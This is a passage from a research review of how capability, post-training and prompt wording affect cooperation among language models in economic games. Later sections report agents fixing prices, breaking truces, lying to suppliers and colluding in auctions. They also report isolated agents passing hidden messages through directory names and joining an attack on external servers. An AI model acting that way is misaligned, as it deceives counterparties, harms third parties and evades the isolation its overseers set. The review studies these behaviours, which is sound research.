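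The ranking of models below Claude depends on the test. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) scores models on 1,535 AI safety scenarios built around games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.88. GPT-5 Nano, the least cooperative model in Affonso's study, scored 0.60, above Gemini 3 Pro at 0.46. A developer's rank can also change over time. In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros described Google's models as ruthless and OpenAI's as trusting, but in Affonso's results Gemini 3 Flash cooperated nine times as often as GPT-5 Mini.

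### Equal averages, different conduct

Two models can have similar cooperation rates but treat their partners very differently. GPT-5.3 cooperated in 23.0 per cent of decisions and Llama 3.3 70B in 19.9 per cent. GPT-5.3 cooperated in 34.0 per cent of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 1.8 per cent after its partner had defected. For Llama, the figures were 14.3 per cent after cooperation and 22.2 per cent after defection. A partner can sometimes gain GPT-5.3's cooperation by cooperating first, but doing so makes Llama slightly less cooperative.

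Affonso sorts the models into types by these two rates. The "strict reciprocators", which include all the Claude models, usually return cooperation and rarely cooperate after a defection. The "grudge-holders", the three Gemini 3 models, almost never cooperate after a defection. Affonso compares them to a strategy that punishes a single defection for the rest of the game.

The data do not establish that Gemini holds grudges, because tit-for-tat also never cooperates right after a defection. The two strategies differ only once the opponent cooperates again, when tit-for-tat cooperates too and a grudge-holder keeps defecting. A cooperation rate based only on the opponent's last move can't distinguish them. Affonso also applies the labels inconsistently. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 72.2 per cent of rounds after the opponent cooperated and 1.5 per cent after a defection. This meets the paper's thresholds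 for a grudge-holder, but the paper lists it as a strict reciprocator.

Forgiveness is rare among the Claude models too. One of the paper's illustrations shows Claude Opus 4.6 cooperating after its opponent defected in the previous round, but in the data it did this less than 5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o Mini did so 18.3 per cent of the time.

### What happens in the last round

The final round can help separate models that cooperate for a later reward from those that cooperate for some other reason, but only if players know when the game ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrected an earlier version on this point. Its models cooperated throughout a 15-round game, but the prompt hadn't included the number of rounds. Affonso's prompts do include it.

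| Model | First round | Ninth round | Tenth and last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 70.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% | 35.7% |
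| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round of its 61 games, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 41 of 72 (57 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 45 to 68 per cent). This difference is far too large to be chance. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round. Overall averages can hide last-round differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated almost equally often over the whole game, but the newer model cooperated nearly twice as often in the last round.

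Gemini 3 Pro's play is close to the best reply to a tit-for-tat opponent. With the standard payoffs of 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 5 for a lone defector, cooperating in all ten rounds against tit-for-tat earns 30 points. Defecting only in the tenth round earns 32, defecting from the ninth round on earns 30, and defecting throughout earns 14. Full backward induction between selfish players would mean defecting from the first round. Gemini 3 Pro took only the first step of that argument, defecting in the last round, and defecting any earlier against tit-for-tat would have lowered its score.

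Opus behaved much the same in the tenth round as in the ninth. Affonso interprets this as the model valuing cooperation for its own sake, and notes that the Claude models' written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But a model that didn't apply backward induction would also behave much the same in both rounds, and Affonso acknowledges that the experiment can't rule this out.

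Weaker models don't seem to adjust their play as a game nears its end. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models in a public goods game with an announced last round. At four of five randomness settings, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, still contributed its usual amount in that round. It contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more, out of 20, when the game had no fixed end. Its contributions apparently depended on whether the game had a fixed end but not on how close that end was, so the last one shouldn't be read as generosity.

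Lack of ability is a less likely explanation for Opus. GPT-4.1, a less capable model from 2025, defected in the last round almost every time, so models of that level can do the necessary reasoning. The change from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 also counts against this explanation, because a more capable model should be better at detecting that the game is about to end. The Claude models may instead identify that defection earns more points in the last round but have no tendency to defect when nobody has asked them to maximise points.

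*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* also found that newer models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) differed widely in the last round, from sustained cooperation to systematic defection. Their predecessors, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, mostly played the last round as they had played earlier rounds. Last-round defection may therefore have become more common as models improved, but only in some model families.

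The prompt's lack of a goal probably matters here. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in a third of Affonso's last rounds, but it almost always defected in CoopEval's one-shot games, where the only round is also the last and every agent was told to maximise its own points. A simple test would be to give Opus the same instruction in the ten-round game. If Opus then defected only at the end, that would show it can apply the argument but doesn't do so unprompted. The test would need several wordings, because Za, Panos and Cuhel found in more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models that identical instructions about "rationality" had opposite effects on different model families.

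## What the comparisons confound

The studies disagree about whether more capable models cooperate more, but they also differ in the tasks they used, what they meant by "more capable", the goals they gave agents and the partners they matched them with. The table lists eight of the comparisons. "Own score" means the prompt told each agent to pursue its own points, units or income.

| Study and game | Models | Sense of "more capable" | Instruction | Direction found | Main rival explanation |
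|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues: fishery, pasture, pollution | Several families, 2023–24 | Larger or newer | Own score, over the long run | Up | Foresight about one's own later catch |
| Vallinder and Hughes: donor game | One model from each of three developers | No ordering | Own score | No trend measurable | Developer |
| Zúñiga Bolívar: written strategies for a prisoner's dilemma | Six models, 2024–26 | Newer | An attitude chosen by the researcher | Little change | The prompt supplies the disposition |
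| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues: public goods with sanctions | Four ordinary models, three reasoning models | Reasoning | None | Down | All the reasoning models came from OpenAI |
| Li and Shirado: one-shot dilemmas | Ordinary and reasoning versions from the same families, 2024–25 | Reasoning | None | Down | Defecting may be correct play |
| Yadav and colleagues: free information sharing | Eight models | Chatbot ranking | The group's revenue | No clear trend | Too few models |
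| Tewolde and colleagues: four dilemmas, with and without institutions | GPT-4o and five entrants from 2025 | Newer | Own score | Down without institutions, up with mediators | Newer models pursue the stated goal better |
| Affonso: ten cooperation games | 25 models | Newer or larger | None | Down for OpenAI's small models, up for Google's Flash models | Post-training and opponents |

When the prompt told agents to pursue their own score, whether more capable models cooperated more or less depended mostly on the rules of the game. Cooperation rose with capability where cooperating led to a higher score, as in the fishery and with a mediator, and fell where defecting did, as in one-shot games. The explanation suggested for CoopEval's results, that newer models are better at pursuing the stated goal, therefore also fits the fishery results.

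### Two models in several games

GPT-4o had the highest survival rate in the fishery but was the least generous of the three models in the donor game. Both prompts told it to pursue its own total over many rounds, so that instruction can't explain the difference. The kind of partner might explain it, since a fishing agent talks to the same four neighbours every month, while a donor can't talk to anyone and has to rely on strangers.

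The two prisoner's dilemma results are easier to compare. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 runs in Li and Shirado's study and about half the time in Tewolde and colleagues' study. The payoffs in the first study are exactly 100 times those in the second, so the incentives were the same, but the prompts differed. Tewolde and colleagues told the model to maximise its own points, asked it to reason in writing before it answered, and let it submit a probability for each action instead of a single choice.

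Written reasoning alone could account for much of the gap between the two studies. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time in Li and Shirado's public goods game and about 20 per cent of the time in the later study's, although contributors in both games get back half of what they put in. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o write out 15 reasoning steps first, without giving it a goal, its rate fell to 33 per cent. The two games don't match exactly, though. Each contributed point gave the other players a total of 1.5 points in Li and Shirado's game and 1 point in the later one, so contributing did less good in the later game.

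Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games but cooperated in 69 per cent of its decisions in Affonso's mostly ten-round games. Repetition can explain much of this difference. When Tewolde and colleagues had the same partners play repeatedly, and kept the instruction to maximise points, average cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 10 to 77 per cent.

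Opponents matter too. In Affonso's data, Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in every first round, in 88.7 per cent of rounds after its opponent had cooperated, and in 8.8 per cent of rounds after a defection. Its scripted opponents had cooperated in 71 per cent of the preceding rounds, so its expected cooperation rate after the first round is

0.71 × 88.7 + 0.29 × 8.8 ≈ 65.5 per cent

Adding the first round gives 69 per cent over ten rounds, which matches the published figure. If Sonnet 4.5's opponents had cooperated only 10 per cent of the time, the average rate in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the same responses would have produced a rate of about 17 per cent in the rounds after the first and 25 per cent overall. Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate could therefore fall by nearly two-thirds without any change in how it responds to its opponents.

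The model cooperated in a third of the last rounds in Affonso's study. Neither repetition nor the choice of opponents explains this. The most likely reason is still that the model was given no goal.

### What a regression could identify

A regression is the usual way to separate several influences on one outcome. For the 25 models, a simple version would be

*C* = *a* + *b* × *K* + *g* × *G* + *r* × *R* + error

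where *C* is a model's cooperation rate, *K* its capability score and *G* its generation. *R* is 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for any other, and *a* is a separate constant for each developer. The coefficient of interest is *b*, the change in cooperation for each extra point of capability when developer, generation and reasoning stay the same.

An invented example shows why each developer needs its own constant in the regression. Company A's two models score 60 and 70 on capability and cooperate 70 and 60 per cent of the time. Company B's score 40 and 50 and cooperate 30 and 20 per cent of the time. A line through all four points rises by 1.4 percentage points for each point of capability. Within each company, however, the more capable model cooperates less, and a regression with developer constants gives a fall of 1 percentage point per point of capability. The pooled line rises only because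 company A's models are more capable and more cooperative than company B's.

Since the constants absorb every average difference between companies, *b* depends only on differences among models from the same company. Developers with a single model, which in Affonso's data are Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, add nothing to the estimate. DeepSeek's two models differ in whether they reason, so they mainly help to estimate *r*. Nearly all the evidence about capability would come from 20 models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

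Affonso gives no capability scores, but the published rates allow a rougher comparison by size and generation. Only four pairs of models have the same developer, generation and kinds of opponent but differ in size:

| Larger and smaller model | Difference in cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano | +23.4 points |
| GPT-5 Mini and Nano | +4.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | +1.4 points |
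| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | +0.6 points |

The larger model cooperated more in all four pairs, but both Claude differences are well within the margin of error. The evidence that size helps therefore comes from OpenAI's smallest models, and it may not apply to frontier models.

Newer generations of models do not consistently cooperate more or less than older ones. The data contain ten comparisons between successive generations of the same size class, facing the same kinds of opponent. Cooperation fell in five and rose in five. The changes ranged from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 28, with an average fall of about 3. Someone who looked only at one company's models could have found a strong trend in either direction.

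*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* has the nearest published regression, which estimates the effects of size and model family together. Each tenfold increase in size lowered the score for closeness to the group's best result by 0.051. Families also differed by more than size explained. Gemma 4 and OLMo were the most cooperative, and Granite 4 and Nemotron were the least. But the score also covers coordination games, where players have to match each other's choices rather than resist a temptation to defect, so the coefficient is not a pure measure of cooperation in dilemmas.

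Comparing models from the same developer does not control for post-training, which a company can change with each release. Suppose some unmeasured feature of post-training raises cooperation by *t* for each unit, and this feature increases by *k* units with each extra point of capability. The regression will then estimate the effect of capability as *b* + *t* × *k* instead of *b*. For example, if a company trained its stronger models harder on competitive tasks, cooperation could appear to fall with capability even if capability had no effect. A larger sample of released models would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

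### How many independent models there are

Models from one company share data and methods, so a sixth Claude model adds less information than a first model from a new developer. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of models, *m* the number per developer, and ρ the correlation between the cooperation rates of two models from the same developer. Affonso's rates imply a ρ of about 0.23. With 25 models and seven developers, *m* averages 3.57, so the effective sample is

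25 / (1 + 2.57 × 0.23) ≈ 16

This assumes that every developer has the same number of models, but OpenAI has eight and three companies have one each. Weighting each developer by its number of models raises *m* to 5.72 and lowers the effective sample to about 12. The estimate of ρ is also uncertain, since values from zero to roughly 0.7 fit the data. A ρ of 0.7 would leave the equivalent of only nine independent models, even if every developer had the same number.

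With 25 independent models, a correlation between capability and cooperation must exceed about 0.40 to differ significantly from zero. The threshold rises to 0.50 with 16 models and 0.58 with 12. These figures are the worst case for a pooled comparison, where all of a company's models are equally capable. If capability varies widely within companies, less information is lost, but the estimate depends more on within-company differences, which post-training can distort.

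### The same model before and after post-training

Post-training can change a model's cooperation a great deal without changing its size or original training. *Coopshift* compares three versions of each of seven openly released models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The base version was trained only to predict text, the second was also trained on example answers, and the third was trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds. The prompts gave a 99 per cent chance of another round and set long-run payoff as the objective.

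The table averages the published cooperation rates over four payoff settings per game, with up to 40 past rounds visible.

| Game | Base | After example answers | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Common-pool resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation game | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance game | 87% | 76% | 78% |

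In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to benefit everybody, and any others reduce their own payoffs without helping the group, so a lower rate of volunteering is not necessarily worse for the group. In the assurance game, a joint project succeeds only if enough players join. Lower cooperation in the public goods and donation games did hurt the agents, which earned less on average than the base versions.

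A longer history also reduced cooperation more after post-training. When the visible record grew from 2 to 40 rounds, cooperation fell by about 1 point in the base models, 8 points after training on example answers and 11 points after the final stage. At each of the two later stages, the fall was larger than the base model's in six of the seven families. But in the traveller's dilemma, where higher claims are better for the pair, both later versions cooperated more than the base version by claiming more.

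Base models are an awkward starting point because some of their apparent cooperation may come from ignoring the payoffs. In the donation game, they gave about 54 per cent of the time whether the others' combined benefit was 2.4 or 1.1 times the donor's cost. In the public goods game, halving the return on a contribution lowered cooperation by about 3 percentage points in the base models and 10 in the fully trained ones. Training on example answers may therefore have both taught the models to use the payoffs and changed what they tend to choose. The last two columns make a fairer comparison because both versions had learned to follow instructions. Their average rates differ by no more than about 7 points.

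Training can also increase cooperation. After Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B further, it cooperated more, although it was no larger. So two models of equal capability can cooperate at very different rates, and a company could reverse an apparent trend between capability and cooperation by changing what it trains for.

### Payoff units, personas and wording

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number should not change the choices of a player who cares only about payoffs. If defecting earned 1 point more than cooperating, it earns 10 points more when payoffs are multiplied by 10, or a tenth of a point more when they are multiplied by 0.1, and is still the better choice. If a model's behaviour changes anyway, the cause must be how the model processes the prompt.

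Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma as suspects under interrogation, each told to minimise its own total penalty. The researchers multiplied the penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and translated the prompt into five languages. Each agent's prompt also included one line describing it as either cooperative or selfish. The table shows the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten factors. The last two columns give the persona effect, the cooperation rate with the cooperative line minus the rate with the selfish one.

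| Model | Lowest | Highest | Persona effect, no penalty above 1 | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 points | +20.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 points | +1.8 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 points | +22.4 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 points | −67.9 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 points | −30.3 points |

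Grok would rank last of the five models at one payoff scale and first at another. Averaging over the models hides most of this variation because their rates often moved in opposite directions. The pooled rate varied by only 15 points, compared with 64 for Grok.

Han and colleagues found the largest changes with small penalties, many of them fractions. Penalties at or above the original size produced no consistent pattern. The hundredfold difference between Li and Shirado's payoffs and those of Tewolde and colleagues may therefore matter less than the difference in their prompts, though Han and colleagues did not test GPT-4o.

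Surprisingly, when no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more after a persona prompt called them selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at the larger scales too. The story may be one reason, because a "cooperative" suspect might be one who helps the police. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Claude and Gemini reversed direction when only the numbers changed. Han and colleagues suggest several other causes, including how models represent fractions and differences in post-training, but their design can't separate them.

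Results also varied with the language of the prompt. Within each model, the range across payoff scales was about twice as wide in the most sensitive language as in the least sensitive. Language itself may not be the cause, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the outcomes as penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward, and the models may have been reacting to that contradiction.

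Even the order in which a prompt lists the options can affect how much a model cooperates. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran twelve open-weight models through five social games, changing one feature of the prompt at a time. Swapping the order of the two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points, though effects this large were unusual. Presenting the same information differently changed behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content, such as with a new persona or a moral framing, did so in 56 of 111.

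Option A always meant cooperating in Li and Shirado's prompts, but it meant defecting in Han and colleagues' game. A model that favours the first option would look cooperative in one study and uncooperative in the other. Affonso shuffled the order of the options every round, which keeps this bias from skewing that comparison.

### Games the models have read about

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks and papers, so a model may recall an answer instead of working one out. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in this game, and they suspect this is because the game is simple or appears often in the training text. More capable models may also be more familiar with the games, because larger models tend to memorize more of their training text and newer ones may have been trained on the studies themselves. A model released in 2026, for example, could have been trained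 on the 2024 paper about the simulated fishery.

Bin Tareaf separated memory from calculation by changing familiar games so that the well-known answer was no longer the best one. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points, and if the other refuses, both normally get nothing. In the changed version, the second player received 40 points for refusing, so refusing earned more than accepting any offer below 40. Each model received the same series of offers, from 10 to 50 points.

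Only the model trained to reason began accepting offers at the point where the new payoffs made accepting worthwhile. Two others moved part of the way, two moved in the wrong direction, and three had no clear threshold. Reasoning seems to have helped that model respond to the actual payoffs, though one reasoning model isn't enough to establish a general effect. A normal-looking answer in the standard game is therefore weak evidence that a model understands its incentives.

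The same experiment included several sizes of two model families from Alibaba. In the Qwen3 family, the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters contributed everything in the last round of a public goods game, the 14-billion model contributed half, and the 32-billion model contributed nothing. In the older Qwen2.5 family, contributions rose with size, from 48 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 79 per cent at 14 billion. Contributions therefore did not change consistently with size, even among models from the same developer.

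### A test that would isolate capability

A cleaner experiment would start with models of several sizes that share the same data and training method. Researchers would then post-train separate copies of each model in the same few ways, such as ordinary assistant training, training that favours cooperation and training that favours winning. Four sizes and three kinds of post-training would make 12 models. Repeating the experiment with models pretrained by several organisations would show whether the result holds beyond one of them.

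The analysis could then use

*C* = *a* + *b* × *S* + *t* × *T* + *i* × *S* × *T* + error

where *S* is the logarithm of model size, *T* marks the post-training treatment, and *a* is a constant for each original training method. Since every size receives every treatment, post-training no longer changes along with size, and the *t* × *k* error disappears. The coefficient *i* shows whether the effect of post-training grows with size. If larger models are simply better at acting on whatever disposition their training gave them, *i* will be large, and size will raise cooperation after one treatment and lower it after another. Benchmark scores for all 12 models would show whether the treatments had changed general ability as well.

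The games would need new stories and payoffs, including some in which cooperating is the selfish choice, to identify models that cooperate or defect by habit. Asking each model separately about the rules would help distinguish a mistake from a preference. Every model would play the same scripted opponents, so that the opponents' behaviour could not change with the model's size or training. Half of the prompts would tell the agent to maximise its own points and half would set no goal. The researchers would also vary the payoff units and shuffle the options.

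No published experiment appears to use this full design, though several use parts of it. *Coopshift* comes closest because it follows models through post-training, but it tests only one size per family. Its main games also use self-play, so each new training stage changes the partners along with the player. In a separate test, different versions received the same record of past play, which solves that problem for single decisions. Bin Tareaf tested several sizes and unfamiliar payoffs, but used finished models whose post-training may have differed by size. Affonso used scripted opponents but did not control training. The most practical next step would be to repeat *Coopshift* at three or four sizes per family against fixed opponents, which would require developers to release the model from every training stage at each size.

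## Whether the trends extend to much more capable agents

A controlled experiment of this kind would show how capability affects cooperation among existing models. The agents people most want to know about will be far more capable, and the same relationship may not hold for them. Researchers can test a forecasting method by applying it to older results and comparing its forecasts with what later models did.

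### Forecasts that later models can check

Extending the trends in Affonso's data in a straight line, the simplest way to forecast cooperation in future models, gives impossible rates within two generations. Cooperation among Google's Flash models rose by about 24 percentage points per generation, and the line through them reaches 80 per cent for the next generation and 104 per cent for the one after. Cooperation among OpenAI's Mini models fell by 22 points per generation, so their line drops below zero at the next generation.

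A curve that flattens near 0 and 100 per cent avoids impossible values. Forecasters usually get one by fitting a straight line to the log-odds, ln(*C* / (1 − *C*)), where *C* is the cooperation rate. This gives 84 and then 95 per cent for the next two Flash generations, and 2 and then 0.6 per cent for the next two Minis. These forecasts still put the two companies' models at opposite extremes, though each company's trend is based on only three models.

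GPT-5.4, which came after GPT-5 Mini, cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. The trend across the Mini models can't fairly be used to predict its rate, because GPT-5.4 is larger and played only against scripted opponents. A fairer test would use the first two generations in one size class to forecast the third, then compare the result with a forecast of no change. The published rates make this possible for three size classes.

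| Size class | First two generations | Forecast from the line | Forecast of no change | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flash | 8.3%, 28.5% | 48.7% | 28.5% | 56.8% |
| OpenAI Mini | 50.3%, 38.5% | 26.7% | 38.5% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI, larger | 53.7%, 23.0% | below 0% | 23.0% | 48.4% |

If the impossible forecast counts as zero, the line misses by 26 points on average and the forecast of no change misses by 29. The line does well for Google and very badly for OpenAI's larger models. Three cases are too few to show which method is better, but with errors this large, neither is useful for planning even one generation ahead.

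The 2024 fishery results would have misled a forecaster in a different way. Across the three GovSim scenarios, the survival rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero to 53.3 per cent over four releases, and a straight line through the four gives about 73 per cent for the next release. A forecaster who applied that trend to cooperation in general would have expected later reasoning models to cooperate more than GPT-4o, but o1 cooperated far less in Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The forecast was more accurate for games like the original. In Borah's shared pool with equal agents, o3 and GPT-5 never failed, though o4-mini failed more than half the time.

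A forecaster who asked why the 2024 models succeeded would have done better. If the models conserved fish because they could foresee their own later catches, there was no reason to expect more giving in a game with no later rounds. That reasoning correctly predicts both results for OpenAI's models, but it would have been wrong about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which kept cooperating in the one-shot game even with extended thinking on.

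### Models released in 2026

The closest thing to a series of results on the newest models comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a business simulation built by the AI testing company Andon Labs. Models run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year and can email one another. They can cooperate mainly by fixing prices at their customers' expense, but each has an incentive to undercut the others.

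According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 still formed price cartels, but less often than earlier Claude models. In similar simulations described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 formed cartels in 4 of 12 runs and the newer Claude Fable 5 in 9 of 12. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but a larger share of its emails also concerned coordination.

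The next two models differed much more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, took part in none over four games. The competitors had also changed, and neither of the new ones colluded, so Opus 5.5 may have had fewer partners to collude with. But it considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, which a lack of willing partners does not explain. Between May and September 2026, collusion among one company's models rose and then vanished. Extrapolating from the first three of these models would have wrongly predicted a further rise.

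Even models that collude don't reliably keep their agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs, the GPT model broke two, and Moonshot's Kimi broke one. These counts would be easier to compare if we knew how many truces each model had made.

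Honesty towards trading partners also differed between models of similar ability. GPT-6 Astra made an average of $15,515 when it ran a machine alone, and GPT-6 Sol made $14,428. Andon Labs never saw Astra lie, but caught Sol telling one supplier about a made-up quote from another. Opus 5.5 refused to collude but was not always honest either. It once told a new supplier that its old prices were about 79% of what it had really paid.

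Models that defect in one-shot games can collude readily in auctions. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a test of models from 2025, rated simulated auctions for illegal coordination. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 reached a high rating in 71 per cent of games, against 26 per cent for V3. The reasoning models o4-mini and o3 did so in 62 and 51 per cent, and GPT-4o in 23 per cent. In Li and Shirado's games, R1 and o1 cooperated less than V3 and GPT-4o. The two results are compatible if reasoning models choose whatever is most profitable, because the auction agents could profit from colluding by communicating and taking turns at profitable trades. There are exceptions, such as Grok 3 Mini, which colluded in only 30 per cent of games with its reasoning set high.

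Recent agents have also cooperated when nobody asked them to. Eichhorn and colleagues report that during evaluations at OpenAI in July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated found they could leave messages for one another in the names of shared directories. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is not evidence of a trend, because it provides no comparison with weaker agents. It does show that cooperation among capable agents can harm others.

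In their own message-board experiment, Eichhorn and colleagues varied how useful communication would be. Agents posted more when they shared more tasks with the others, and least when they could collect the most data on their own. Some also answered a note that a fictitious agent had left in a shared folder, even though their instructions didn't mention the folder or any other agent.

### Why greater capability might favour cooperation

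The main theoretical argument for optimism starts from the folk theorem, a standard result about games that players repeat indefinitely. According to the theorem, selfish players who care enough about the future can sustain in equilibrium any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could secure against hostile opponents. They do this by punishing anyone who departs from the pattern. Mutual cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is one such pattern. A more capable agent should be better at seeing that the pattern is available, working out which threats support it, and explaining it to a partner.

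Capable agents should also make fewer mistakes, and small differences in error rates add up over a long relationship. Suppose two players cooperate until either one defects and then defect forever. If each defects by mistake in 1 per cent of its moves, cooperation has only a 13 per cent chance of surviving 100 rounds:

(0.99 × 0.99)^100 ≈ 0.13

If 0.1 per cent of moves are mistakes, the chance is 82 per cent. More forgiving strategies do better, but they also lose payoffs to unintended retaliation.

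Experiments with people support this part of the argument. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos gave participants a test of abstract pattern puzzles and sorted them into higher- and lower-scoring groups without telling them. Within each group, pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 75 per cent chance of another round. Mutual cooperation paid each player 48 units and mutual defection paid 25. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the other got 12. Against a partner who cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, cooperating earns 192 units on average and defecting from the start earns 125, so the long-run incentive to cooperate was strong.

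The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups began with similar cooperation rates. Cooperation then rose to almost full in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones. An earlier working paper by the same team traced the gap to small but persistent differences in how people responded to a partner's cooperation, and found no difference between the groups when another round was less likely. On this evidence, intelligence helped people benefit from a long relationship but did not make them more generous.

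Jones reached a similar conclusion from older data in *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008). He compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. He found that students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, a standard admissions test. Universities also differ in wealth, culture and how well their students know one another, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that sorts people by ability.

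Language models may not follow the human pattern, because they don't play simple games much like people do. People cooperate in 20 to 50 per cent of prisoner's dilemma decisions, depending on the study. Bin Tareaf tested twelve open-weight models and found that each cooperated either far more often than that or not at all. People's contributions to a public good usually decline over repeated rounds, but only one of the twelve models showed this decline. A simple programmed player that matches what others give also showed it, with contributions falling from 48 to 7 per cent of its endowment. If the models don't adjust to their partners as people do, greater intelligence may not affect their cooperation in the same way.

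Advanced agents might also have ways to cooperate that people lack. For example, programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if each player submits a program that cooperates when the other player's program is identical and defects otherwise. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extend the idea to agents with private information, which can commit to reveal it only to a counterpart that has committed not to take advantage of it. They prove a version of the folk theorem that gives conditions under which these agents can avoid all waste.

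This argument assumes that one agent can verify how another will decide, but none of the experiments tests this assumption. An agent cannot tell what a language model will do in a new situation just by having access to its weights. CoopEval's good results with contracts and mediators relied on guaranteed enforcement, so they provide little evidence about whether capable agents could build such a guarantee themselves, or would trust one that a rival had built.

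### Why capable agents might still fight

The folk theorem also supports pessimism, because it allows too many outcomes besides full cooperation. Permanent defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and so are many unequal arrangements. With the payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1 used earlier, one player might defect every third round while the other always cooperates. The first player then averages 2.33 points a round and the second 1.33. Both do better than the 1 point they would get from constant defection, so the threat of constant defection can sustain the arrangement if the players are patient. Two capable agents may each see this and insist on the arrangement that favours them. With better foresight, both can see what is at stake, but that does not determine which of them gives way.

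Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) sets out when bargaining fails even between fully rational parties. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, and side A would win a fight 60 per cent of the time. If fighting costs each side 10, A expects 50 from a fight and B expects 30. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both at least as well off as fighting. Such a range always exists because fighting is always costly, which makes it puzzling that rational parties ever fight.

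Private information is one answer. Suppose A doesn't know B's cost of fighting, which is either 5 or 25. B would then expect either 35 or 15 from a fight, and would accept a demand by A of up to 65 in the first case and 85 in the second. A can demand 65 and be sure of a deal. Or it can demand 85, which the high-cost B accepts and the low-cost B fights, leaving A with an expected 50. If *q* is the probability that B's cost is high, the larger demand pays when

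85*q* + 50 × (1 − *q*) > 65

which is true when *q* is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. A sensible A will then run a real risk of a fight that both sides would rather avoid. The low-cost B can't prevent it by announcing its cost, because a high-cost B would make the same announcement.

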